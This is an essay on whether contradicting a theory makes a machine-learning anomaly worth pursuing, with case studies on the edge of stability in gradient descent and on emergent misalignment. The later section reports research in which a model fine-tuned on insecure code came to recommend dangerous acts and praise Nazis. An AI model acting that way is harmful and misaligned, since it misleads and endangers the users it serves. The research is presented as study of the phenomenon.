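# Contradiction of a current theory as a reason to pursue an anomaly in machine learning

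## Anomalies, theories and the difference between conflict and silence

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers who study these networks often meet anomalies, which are observations they did not expect and cannot yet explain. Explaining one can take months of experiments, so suppose a laboratory has time for only one of two anomalies. In the first, networks get worse at a task as they get larger, then improve again past a certain size, although students learn that the decline should continue. In the second, engineers train a language model further on one narrow harmful task, and it begins to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which no theory gave a reason to expect or rule out. One proposed criterion favours the first anomaly because it contradicts an explanation that people rely on,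 and gives less weight to the second because it is surprising only for lack of an explanation.

The choice of which anomalies to pursue directs a good deal of research effort. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, searched the papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted in 2024 for the names of three well-known anomalies. At least one name appeared in 149 papers at one conference, 132 at another and 108 at the third. They define such phenomena broadly, as surprising observations that appear to disagree with existing expectations of how networks function. But an expectation can rest on a proved theorem or on little more than habit, and contradiction is of no use as a criterion for pursuing an anomaly until someone separates the two.

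### How a network learns

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a neuron has inputs of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted sum is −2.0, which an S-shaped activation function turns into about 0.12, and that number goes on to the next layer of neurons. The weights, along with some constant offsets, are the network's parameters. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a photograph. (Engineers also use the word for the raw input values, which is a different sense.)

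Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Gradient descent does this by moving every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write the rule as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the parameters, t is the training step, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which scales each update. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

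A network may do well on its training examples only because it has memorized them, so researchers hold some examples back. Training error is the average loss on the examples used in training, and test error is the average loss on the held-back ones. Researchers use test error to estimate the error the model would make over an unlimited number of new examples from the same source, which nobody can compute exactly. Generalization is how well the model performs on data it did not train on.

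A model overfits when it matches its training examples more closely than the pattern behind them. The usual symptom is a training error far below the test error. Weight decay, a common remedy, pulls the weights towards zero during training. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, argues that a model whose parameters may take any value is more complex than one whose parameters stay within a narrow range, and that more complex models overfit more easily.

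### What counts as a theory

The prevailing theory in an area is the explanation that most researchers there rely on. In machine learning its strength varies a great deal.

Theorems are at the strong end. Glivenko and Cantelli derived the rate at which training error converges to the error on new data, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended the result to more general classes of functions, according to Dive into Deep Learning. If training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, results of this kind guarantee that, with high probability, the gap between the two errors stays below a bound. The bound loosens as the class of functions grows richer and tightens as the number of examples grows. No observation can contradict a theorem whose assumptions hold, so an apparent conflict means that an assumption failed or that people read more into the theorem than it states.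 It is easy to read too much into a bound, because a guarantee that error will not exceed some value is compatible with an error far below it.

Quantitative models make more precise predictions but have less theoretical support. Neural scaling laws, for example, are fitted formulas that relate a network's test performance to quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Simon and colleagues class them with empirical laws of physics, such as Kepler's and Ohm's, and list predicting them as one of the field's open problems. Because a scaling law gives a numerical prediction, researchers can measure how far a network's performance deviates from it.

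A working assumption, an unproved belief that guides practice, is weaker still. For example, Oregon State University teaches students in its course notes that test error falls and then, after a certain point, rises as training lengthens or the model grows. Another working assumption is that each neuron stands for one feature. Such beliefs count as theories here because a definition limited to theorems and formulas, though tidier, would miss most of what guides the field. Simon and colleagues concede that people found today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Including working assumptions does make the definition vaguer, because they seldom come with stated limits and researchers can disagree afterwards about whether anyone really held them.

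### From Kuhn's anomalies to Laudan's

The broad sense of "anomaly" comes from the history of science. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that discovery begins when scientists recognise that an observation violates the expectations of their paradigm, the framework of theories and methods that a field shares. In some of his cases, the discovery plainly conflicts with an existing theory. For example, Lavoisier's interpretation of the gas now known as oxygen contradicted the phlogiston theory of combustion.

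X-rays fit the pattern less well. In 1895, when Wilhelm Roentgen noticed a screen glowing at some distance from his shielded cathode-ray apparatus, no accepted theory ruled out a new kind of radiation, and physicists already knew of infrared and ultraviolet light. Lord Kelvin nevertheless pronounced X-rays an elaborate hoax. Kuhn traced the shock to laboratory routine. Physicists all over Europe used cathode-ray equipment and took for granted that it gave off nothing like X-rays. If Roentgen was right, they had been producing the rays for years without knowing it and would have to redo some of their finished work.

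Kuhn's term "anomaly" covers both oxygen and X-rays. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew finer distinctions in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), where he treated theories as attempts to solve problems. *Scientific Rationality and Progress* (Moser, 1991) describes how Laudan classified empirical problems. A problem is solved if some theory has solved it and unsolved otherwise. It is anomalous for a particular theory if that theory has failed to solve it and a rival has succeeded. Kuhn did not require a rival's success, and this condition doesn't help someone who must choose what to pursue before any rival exists. An anomaly in Laudan's sense raises doubts about a theory without obliging anyone to reject it.

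Laudan also divided anomalies by their logical relation to the theory. Let T be the theory together with its background assumptions, and e a description of the observation. If T implies that e is false, e is a refuting anomaly. If T implies neither e nor its negation, T is silent on e. Silence is a defect only when e is a striking fact within the theory's domain, meaning the phenomena its users expect it to cover. Laudan called such a fact a non-refuting anomaly. Inflation is not an anomaly for a theory of tides, because it is outside that theory's domain.

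His best-known example is the motion of the planets, which Caamaño-Alegre reconstructs in detail in *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies*. All the known planets circle the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Newton's laws determine how a planet moves once its position and velocity are given, but a solar system with one planet orbiting in the opposite direction would obey them just as well. Newton noticed this himself, thought chance an unlikely explanation and appealed to divine intervention. In 1796 Laplace proposed a physical explanation, in which the Sun began as a rotating cloud that cooled, contracted and spun faster. Rims of gas broke away from the cloud and condensed into planets, which kept its direction of rotation. Laplace retained all of Newton's laws and added a starting condition and a process of contraction.

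The most famous non-refuting anomaly in astronomy ended with the theory intact and extended, but in other cases the theory was replaced. Geologists once attributed mountains to the shrinking of a cooling Earth, a theory that did not explain why the coastlines of separate continents fit together. People had known of the fit since the 16th century. Alfred Wegener made it part of his theory of continental drift in 1915, and plate tectonics replaced the contraction theory in the 1960s.

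Krips (1980), in *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"*, argued that more traditional accounts of evidence could accommodate Laudan's supposedly new class of anomalies. If the only good explanation of a fact requires a hypothesis that the theory lacks, the fact supports that hypothesis in the ordinary way. Caamaño-Alegre objects that Laudan and Krips both take for granted that the fact belongs to the theory's domain.

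### Deciding what a theory should cover

If a theory's domain has no fixed boundary, defenders can dismiss an awkward fact as outside it, and critics can unfairly blame the theory for every striking fact it leaves unexplained. To decide what belongs in the domain, Caamaño-Alegre starts from the theory's standard applications, the cases that show students and researchers how to use it. A fact the theory doesn't address still belongs if people can describe it in the theory's own or borrowed concepts, and if it either resembles the standard applications or has a close causal connection to them. One way to check the causal connection is to ask what could have caused the fact other than something involving a standard application.

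The shared direction of the planets passes. Newtonian mechanics already explained the paths of comets and planets' deviations from their orbits, which include the direction of motion, and any likely cause of a common direction would involve forces acting on bodies. The fit of the coastlines also passes, because a likely cause, the break-up of a continent, is a deformation of the Earth's crust, which was the contraction theory's main subject. The relative sizes of the planets' orbits fail. Kepler tried to explain them by nesting regular solids inside one another, but astronomers now regard the ratios as accidents of history that need no such explanation. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, also fails for much of the 19th century, because it belonged to no single field, and biologists, chemists and physicists in several specialities all looked for its cause.

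In machine learning, the causal half of the test is too easy to pass. Gradient descent and the training data shape nearly everything a trained network does, so almost any odd behaviour has a close causal connection to the standard applications of any theory of training. The test therefore depends on similarity, which is a matter of judgment. It helps to ask whether the odd fact concerns a quantity that the theory already deals with, under conditions the theory assumes. Statistical learning theory deals with the gap between training and test error when both sets of examples come from the same distribution, so an unexplained fact about that gap, under that condition, falls within its scope. Simon and colleagues note that neural networks generalize better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain. By this test, that success is a non-refuting anomaly, because it violates none of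 the theory's bounds but concerns the very gap they are meant to limit.

### Three classes, provisionally applied

Laudan's distinction and the domain test together yield three classes of anomaly. A refuting anomaly contradicts what a prevailing theory implies. A non-refuting anomaly lies within the theory's domain, but the theory implies nothing about it. A surprise without a theory is an observation about which no theory made a prediction or should have made one, as was the case with Brownian motion at first.

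An anomaly's class always depends on which belief the observation is compared with. X-rays contradicted no theory of radiation, but they did contradict an assumption built into the use of cathode-ray tubes. Whether they count as a refuting anomaly depends on whether an unstated assumption qualifies as a theory. The same difficulty affects the four machine-learning examples below, so all four classifications are provisional.

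| Observation | Belief to hold it against | Provisional class | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent: test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows | Past a certain size, larger models do worse | Refuting | Whether the belief followed from theory or only from teaching |
| Polysemantic neurons: one neuron responds to several unrelated features | Each neuron stands for one feature | Refuting | How firmly researchers held the belief |
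| Grokking: good test performance arrives long after perfect training performance | Statistical learning theory, whose bounds give no timetable for generalization | Non-refuting | It does contradict the informal expectation that test results track training results |
| Emergent misalignment: fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task leads to broad harmful behaviour | None that covered how far such training spreads | Surprise without a theory | Whether some theory of generalization should have covered it |

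The last row depends on the condition about distributions. Conversations unrelated to the fine-tuning task do not come from the same source as the fine-tuning examples, and Dive into Deep Learning warns that without a shared source, nothing follows about generalization unless one adds a further assumption. Someone who thinks the field should have had such an assumption by then could reasonably move the example up a class.

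### Pursuit is not acceptance

Classifying an anomaly does not settle what to do about it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Lecture 14* (2020), describes accepting an idea as treating it as true, which is close to believing it. Pursuing an idea means deciding to work with it and explore it, and a scientist can have good reasons to do so without much confidence that the idea is right. Laudan, who drew this distinction, argued in *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981) that in the 16th century it was reasonable to work on Copernicus's Sun-centred system but unreasonable to accept it on the evidence then available. He also thought it irrational to accept continental drift in the 1930s, but held that scientists are free to develop a theory they cannot yet accept.

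The criterion of contradiction is only a proposal about which anomalies to pursue. An anomaly that refutes a theory may be an excellent reason to stop accepting it and still not be worth a year's work, for instance if the theory is a rule of thumb that hardly anyone needed. A researcher may also go on trusting a theory while working full time on a result that seems to break it, hoping to find a faulty measurement or a hidden assumption. Laudan's own rule for pursuit was that it is always rational to work in the research tradition, or family of theories, that is currently solving problems fastest. Applying that rule requires a track record, which a week-old anomaly doesn't have, so a researcher deciding whether to spend months on it needs some other sign of promise.

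## The case for pursuing anomalies that contradict a theory

Contradiction could be that sign of promise, because it depends on what a theory implies and not on how the anomaly turns out. Four arguments support using it that way. They apply especially clearly to one case in which neural network training continued past a limit where it should have broken down according to theory.

### What a researcher gains from a contradiction

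If a theory rules out an observation and the observation is genuine, something in the theory is false. A researcher who knows nothing else about the anomaly can still expect an explanation of it to expose the mistake. But if the theory implies nothing about an odd result, the whole theory may be true, and the explanation may turn out to be a quirk of one dataset.

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry between refuting a theory and confirming it. In a passage that appears in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025), he advised scientists testing a new theory to choose predictions that the current theory does not yield, and above all predictions that it contradicts. Someone with an unexplained anomaly has no new theory yet, so treating contradiction as a reason to pursue the anomaly extends his advice to an earlier stage of research.

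A contradiction also narrows the search for an explanation. A failed prediction is derived from a limited number of premises, and at least one of them is false. Laplace had no such list when he explained why the planets orbit in the same direction, and nothing in Newton's laws pointed to his rotating cloud. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn writes that scientists facing a fundamental conflict push the existing rules harder than ever to see where and how far they still work, and look for ways to make the breakdown more striking. Both require rules that made a prediction.

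Finding the false premise is more valuable when more people rely on it. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn observes that scientists value a discovery more the further they think it departed from expectations. One of his examples is an 18th-century test for the "goodness" of air. Chemists mixed two volumes of a gas with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left one volume. The oxygen that Joseph Priestley and Lavoisier had prepared left about the same, so both men took it for a kind of air. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing remained. Chemists who used the standard recipe had assumed that no gas could behave as oxygen does. Once that belief was corrected, they had reason to doubt any result that depended on the recipe.

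Finally, the old theory's successes help researchers judge its replacement, which has to reproduce them as well as explain the anomaly. An ad hoc hypothesis, which fits one observation and predicts nothing beyond it, will usually fail to reproduce them. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth, was only half the observed motion. Some people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravity. According to Kuhn, nobody took these proposals very seriously, and any altered law would have had to match everything the original already explained. When there is no earlier theory, an explanation only has to fit the anomaly, and many explanations can do that.

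### Kuhn's warning about ordinary anomalies

Kuhn's view is hard to use in support of the criterion, because he held that even in normal science, his term for routine research within an accepted framework, every theory faces observations that conflict with it. He thought a scientist who stops to examine each one will seldom get significant work done. Newtonian physics gave the wrong speed for sound and the wrong motion for Mercury, and physicists knew of both discrepancies for a long time and set them aside. Experiments on heat, done for a different purpose, eventually resolved the first. General relativity accounted for the second, but Mercury had played no part in the crisis that led to that theory.

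Kuhn thought there was probably no fully general answer to what makes an anomaly worth concentrated effort. One of his examples, the problem of ether drag, fits the criterion of contradicting a current theory well, because it called into question explicit and fundamental claims of physicists who accepted Maxwell's theory. His other reasons have little to do with logic. The errors in Ptolemy's astronomy mattered because they got in the way of designing calendars and casting horoscopes, and because astronomers had struggled with them for so long. Discrepancies in weight became pressing for chemists only once they had better techniques for handling gases.

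Kuhn also maintained that new theories arise only from anomalies that persistently fail to fit existing ones. But a fact can fail to fit a theory without contradicting it, as X-rays did, so this claim is not strong support for pursuing contradictions in particular. Kuhn's history supports the narrower criterion of pursuing anomalies that conflict with a fundamental, widely used belief and have survived the first routine attempts to explain them away.

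### A limit that training should not cross

The theory in the neural-network case concerns how large a learning rate, or step size, gradient descent can tolerate. Take a loss with a single weight x and the shape of a parabola, L(x) = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The slope at x is Sx, so one step with step size η gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηSx(t) = (1 − ηS)x(t).

The lowest point is at x = 0, so x is also the error. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηS, and the error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1. For positive curvature, S must therefore be less than 2/η.

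With a step size of 0.1, the curvature limit is 2/0.1 = 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the error by −0.9. The weight overshoots the bottom every time but lands a little closer to it, and after 50 steps an error of 1 has shrunk to about 0.005. At a curvature of 21, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, and the same error grows to about 117 after 50 steps.

The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction in weight space. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes these curvatures. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. On a quadratic loss, a parabola generalized to many dimensions, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η.

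A similar limit holds for losses of other shapes. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) states the classical guarantee that the loss falls steadily whenever the sharpness is below 2/η. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) gives the lemma behind it. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, one step lowers the loss by at least η(2 − ηℓ)/2 times the squared length of the gradient. With η = 0.1 and ℓ = 19, that multiplier is 0.005. With ℓ = 21 it is −0.005, so the lemma no longer guarantees a decrease. Gradient descent works on neural networks, and the natural explanation was that their sharpness stays below the limit throughout training.

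### What happened at the limit

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of networks during training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the entire training set. Their main example was a small network that learned to classify 5,000 photographs. At a very small step size, its sharpness rose almost continuously but never reached the limit. They named this rise progressive sharpening.

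At a step size of 0.01, where the limit is 200, the sharpness climbed to 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew, as they would on a parabola, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Contrary to the prediction, training did not diverge. The loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability. The team found it in eleven small architectures, each trained with two loss functions, and in a Transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on text.

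Taking smaller steps is not a practical way for engineers to avoid the edge. If a VGG, a standard image network, were trained with infinitely small steps, its sharpness would rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

The finding has limits. Sharpness rises much less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy data. With cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, it often drops near the end of training. Most importantly, engineers almost never use full-batch training. They use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and under this method sharpness does not settle at a value predictable from the step size. The exact numerical conflict therefore applies to full-batch training, a simplified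 version of what engineers do.

The lemma remains true, because its assumption about sharpness did not hold in the experiments. The experiments refuted the belief that the assumption describes neural-network training, and much depended on that belief. Some published proofs that training succeeds included the claim that the loss falls at every step. According to a well-known rule, the step size should ideally be 1 divided by the current sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues tried the rule on one network, it did worse than a fixed step size of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed step often made the loss rise. The consequences were smaller for everyday engineering, which relies little on theory.

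### Which belief was false?

The main logical objection to the criterion comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the mathematics. If the hypothesis and these assumptions together imply that something will not happen, and it does, the contradiction proves that at least one of them is false. It does not show which, and the false one may be trivial.

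The observed motion of the moon's perigee contradicted predictions made from Newton's theory, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the fault lay in the mathematics used to apply the theory, and the inverse-square law stood. Popper was suspicious of people who rescue a theory by blaming the instruments or an imperfect grasp of the theory, but in this case the excuse was correct. Anyone who had spent the previous decade on a new law of gravity would have started from a real contradiction but wrongly assumed that the law was at fault.

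Duhem's objection applies to the edge of stability too. The prediction that training would diverge above a sharpness of 200 depended on the assumptions that sharpness was measured correctly, that 2/η was the right limit for a real network, and that the loss around the current weights was close enough to a quadratic. The sharpness might also have stopped rising for a reason unrelated to stability. Cohen and colleagues ran experiments that distinguish between these possibilities.

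They first varied the step size, and the sharpness levelled off near 2/η whenever the step size was large enough for it to reach that limit. This would be unlikely if the measurement were faulty or the limit irrelevant. They also added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and changes the theoretical limit. For a step size of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, their formulas give a limit of 380 for one standard version of momentum and about 136 for another. In the settings they tested, the sharpness rose to the limit for the version in use and levelled off there.

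Next they trained a network at a step size of 2/200 until its sharpness settled at 200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300, so the step size, not a natural maximum, had been holding it at 200.

In the decisive experiment, the team switched from the real loss to its quadratic approximation around the current weights at six moments in a run, then continued training. The two versions behaved almost identically at the three moments before the edge, but at the three moments after it, training on the approximation quickly diverged while training on the real loss kept making progress. Each comparison started from the same weights with the same step size, so only the shape of the loss differed. The false premise was that a quadratic describes the loss well enough to predict what happens next.

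These experiments show that Duhem's problem is manageable when researchers can change one premise at a time. Neural networks are unusually suited to this because, as Simon and colleagues point out, researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value. An 18th-century astronomer, by contrast, could not rerun the moon's orbit under a different law of gravity. The advantage is smaller when the contradicted theory is only a working assumption, because there may be no explicit derivation whose premises researchers can change.

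### Repairing the theory

The experiments had shown that the fault lay in what the quadratic approximation leaves out, starting with the third-order term, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. Damian and colleagues showed that this term can explain why training does not diverge. When the weights swing a distance x to either side of the valley floor, the term adds ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness to the gradient of the loss. Because x is squared, the addition has the same sign on both sides. The swings largely cancel from one step to the next, but the additions accumulate, and since gradient descent moves against the gradient, they carry the weights towards lower sharpness.

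Let y be the sharpness minus the limit 2/η. In simplified form, the mechanism, which they call self-stabilization, consists of two equations:

x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) ≈ y(t) + η(α − ½βx(t)²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training pushes the sharpness up, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once it passes the limit, y is positive and the swings grow. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. Once it drops below the limit, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again.

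The first equation is the old theory. With η = 0.1 and a sharpness of 21, y is 1 and the factor is −1.1, the same as for the parabola. The revised theory keeps the classical account of how swings grow and shrink, and adds an account of how they affect the sharpness. It also explains why the loss falls in the long run. Training stays close to a path along which the loss falls steadily and the sharpness stays at or below 2/η.

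Damian and colleagues compared a fuller version of these equations with real training runs on three small networks, two for classifying images and one for classifying text. The equations tracked the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the steady path. But the analysis assumes that only one direction has reached the limit. Usually several do, and the motion then becomes much more chaotic. Some runs, especially those with logistic loss, also violated an assumption about still higher-order terms and required a generalized version of the equations.

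Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, dealt with the several directions by giving up on predicting each swing. They averaged the swings out and derived an equation, the central flow, for the smooth path that remains. With one direction at the limit, it is

dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)],

where θ stands for the weights, S for the sharpness and σ² for the average squared size of the swings. The researchers found σ² by requiring that the sharpness stay exactly at 2/η, which gives σ² = 2α/β. That is the value of x² at which the two forces balance in the earlier equations, so the two derivations agree.

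The derivation of the central flow assumes that the sharpness stays at the limit, so observing that it does is not evidence for the central flow. If the central flow predicted nothing else, it would be an ad hoc hypothesis. The team therefore tested its predictions of other quantities: the path of the weights, the size of the swings in each direction and the smoothed loss curve. They ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting point on six architectures, with two loss functions each. The two paths generally stayed close together, while gradient flow, the standard smooth approximation, drifted much further from gradient descent once training reached the edge. In one image network, three directions were at the limit at the same time, and the central flow accurately predicted the average squared swing in each, although the individual swings looked erratic.

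The old theory's successes also constrained the new one, as they should according to the fourth argument. Below the limit, gradient flow already described training well, and the central flow reduces to it exactly there. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that a rival correction by Barrett and Dherin, which penalises large gradients, slightly improved on gradient flow below the limit but failed at the edge.

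The repair is incomplete. The derivation of the central flow is informal, and the experiments that support it cover only small networks because the calculations require a lot of computation. The flow is less accurate at large step sizes and in networks with abrupt activation functions, and it does not yet apply to stochastic training. Researchers also have not settled on a single statement of the limit. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several versions for different situations.

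Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening, the rise in sharpness during training. Classical theory makes no prediction about it, so the same experiments produced one anomaly that contradicted the theory and one that it didn't cover. Damian and colleagues had a mechanism for the first about eighteen months after the 2021 paper. For the second, researchers have partial results for simple cases and know some of the conditions that affect it. For example, sharpness rises more in deeper and narrower networks. One would expect this difference in progress if a failed derivation helps researchers search for an explanation, though this is a single comparison and the second problem may be harder. The contradiction also depended on progressive sharpening, because most networks would never have reached the limit if sharpness had not risen.

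## The case for pursuing surprises that no theory addressed

The criterion of contradiction can favour an anomaly only if there is already a theory for it to contradict. In machine learning, which theories exist depends a good deal on what theorists found convenient to analyse. Full-batch gradient descent is simple enough for proofs, so theorists had derived a stability limit that experiments could contradict. Nobody had comparable mathematics for how further training changes a language model's behaviour towards users. A laboratory that applied the criterion strictly would keep studying topics that theorists had already chosen, and in a young field those topics cover a small part of what networks do.

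More anomalies qualify for pursuit if working assumptions count as theories, because an observation can contradict those too. But a researcher who wants a contradiction can nearly always find some unwritten expectation that an odd result has violated, so the criterion then excludes hardly anything. A stricter definition of a theory avoids this problem, but then the criterion doesn't apply to most of the field.

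### Silence as a defect

An observation can expose a weakness in a theory without contradicting it. Laudan (1997), in *How about Bust?*, argued that a theory's failure to explain well-established facts in its domain matters at least as much as its errors. He found the same view in Duhem, who thought a theory should "save the phenomena", meaning account for all the principal known facts about its subject. On a more recent reading, a theory saves the phenomena if everything it implies about observable things is true, a standard it could meet by implying very little.

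Laudan thought that removing a contradiction between a theory and an observation still leaves a problem if the theory doesn't explain the observation. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and the assumption that no large unseen body was nearby. They trusted the laws far more than the assumption, so they could have removed the contradiction by dropping the assumption, but that would not have explained the path Uranus actually took. Adams and Le Verrier instead calculated the orbit of a planet that would account for the motion, and Galle found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. In Laudan's view, it is reasonable to protect a theory from an anomaly only after someone has found a new assumption that explains the anomaly and passes an independent test.

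This argument gives non-refuting anomalies the same weight as refuting ones, at least when scientists are judging a theory. It is weaker as advice about what to pursue, since a fact can count heavily against a theory and still make a poor research project. It also gives no reason to pursue a surprise that no theory was expected to explain. The case for pursuing those rests on the history of experiment.

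### Brownian motion before molecules

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that observations can stay reliable while the theories around them change. One of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, is the microscope. Ernst Abbe made a major change to the theory of the microscope when he showed the importance of diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes small structures, but people went on trusting the images. One reason was that they could interfere with a specimen, for instance by injecting fluid into a cell, and watch what happened.

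If observations can stand on their own in this way, scientists can learn a good deal about a phenomenon before they have a theory of it. In *Entering New Fields* (1997), Steinle described what he called exploratory experimentation, which scientists do without a specific theory to guide them. They typically turn to it when a field has no theory, and sometimes not even the concepts to form one.

Brownian motion is a good example. Coko's *Controlling the Invisible* traces its history from 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown, studying fertilization in a plant, noticed that particles from its pollen jittered in water. Earlier observers had attributed such movements to some kind of life in the particles. Brown found the same motion in particles from other plants, including specimens that had been dead for a century, and then in powdered window glass, rocks and a fragment of the Sphinx. Burning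 the material first made no difference. He also concluded that neither currents nor evaporation caused the motion, and he declined to guess at what did.

The French physiologist François Raspail replied with a long list of mundane causes, including evaporation, the vibrations of large towns and movements of the observer's hands. Adolphe Brongniart, a botanist, tested several of them. He put a drop of water in a tiny glass capsule and covered it with a thin film of mica to prevent evaporation, and the particles kept moving. Brongniart believed that pollen granules were the plant equivalent of sperm and moved by themselves. He was wrong about that, but his control was still good, which is the kind of independence from theory Hacking had in mind.

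The history also shows how much the lack of a theory can delay an explanation. Coko explains that varying the circumstances worked better for ruling out causes of Brownian motion than for finding one. Physicists developed the kinetic theory, in which matter consists of constantly moving molecules, without drawing on Brownian motion. Scientists recognised molecular motion as its most probable cause only at the end of the century. The physicist Jean Perrin then made Brownian motion part of a broader case for molecules that drew on 13 distinct phenomena. According to *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment* (2023), Hacking used Perrin's case as an example of an argument that rules out coincidence.

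Physicists lost useful evidence by ignoring Brownian motion, although a supporter of the criterion could fairly say that Brown's contemporaries had better things to do than work for seventy years on an anomaly without an explanation. Brownian motion could have answered some of the main objections to the early kinetic theory and supported the controversial claim that the second law of thermodynamics holds only statistically at the scale of molecules. It contradicted no physical theory at first, but it turned out to conflict with the belief that the second law was absolute. Nobody could have known this in 1827, because physicists had not yet formulated the law.

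### An accidental discovery in language models

Emergent misalignment also began as a side observation. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues were testing whether language models can describe habits they picked up in fine-tuning. One of their models had learned to write insecure code, Evans told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025. When the team asked it to rate its alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour fits human intentions), it gave itself a low score. Betley then asked it questions unrelated to code, and some of the answers were vicious. Evans suspected at first that fine-tuning had simply broken the model.

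The fine-tuning set had 6,000 coding requests with answers. The user seemed to be a novice, and the code in each answer contained a security vulnerability that the answer did not mention. After one pass through this data, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, sometimes recommended dangerous activities to a bored user. When the team asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

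The team reported misaligned answers at a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. The lower figure is the fairer estimate of how widely the behaviour spread, because selection could not inflate it. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples. A later article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reported that the highest rate across several models was about 50%.

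Two controls narrowed down the cause. In the first, the team kept nearly the same requests but replaced the insecure answers with secure code. Misalignment disappeared or fell to 1 or 2%, which Evans thought might be ordinary randomness after such specialised training. In the second, they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for vulnerable examples for a computer security class. Most of the misalignment went away again. Since the code was the same, the misalignment must have come from what the exchange implied about the assistant's intentions towards the user.

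Before publishing, the team also gave researchers a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans calls this "a little survey", so it is weak evidence, but it recorded opinions before hindsight could affect them.

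More than a year later, Owain Evans said that he was still not really aware of any theoretical model or conceptual argument for this kind of generalization. Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) recorded the interview on 30 June and 1 July, and 80,000 Hours published it as *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

### Was there really no theory?

The best-developed opposing view is simulator theory, which a writer using the name Janus set out in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. A language model first learns to continue text from books and the internet. According to the theory, this teaches it to imitate whatever produced that text, including many kinds of people. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the others, but the model can still produce the others.

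On this view, fine-tuning works like evidence about which character is speaking. Bayes' rule gives

P(character | data) ∝ P(data | character) × P(character).

A malicious character who sabotages code but is otherwise kind would write the insecure code, and so would one who is malicious about everything. The data are equally probable under either character, so fine-tuning cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. If the second was nine times as likely as the first beforehand, it still is afterwards. Text from the internet presumably contains far more people who are malicious in general than people who are malicious only when they write code. The security-class control also fits this explanation, because a helpful assistant would supply vulnerable code to a student who asked for it, so the data are not evidence against that character. Evans favours a similar explanation, though he says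 his team does not have a full one.

Taken literally, the calculation predicts a much larger change than the one observed. Suppose the helpful assistant starts out 1,000 times as likely as the malicious characters, and each example is ten times as probable if the speaker is malicious. The odds are even after three examples and 1,000 to 1 in favour of a malicious speaker after six. The real model was trained on 6,000 examples and still answered most questions normally. Evans suggests that the model largely keeps its old character on ordinary questions because they look very unlike coding requests, and that training changes the model less once it reliably writes vulnerable code. Both ideas are plausible, but they are additions to the theory.

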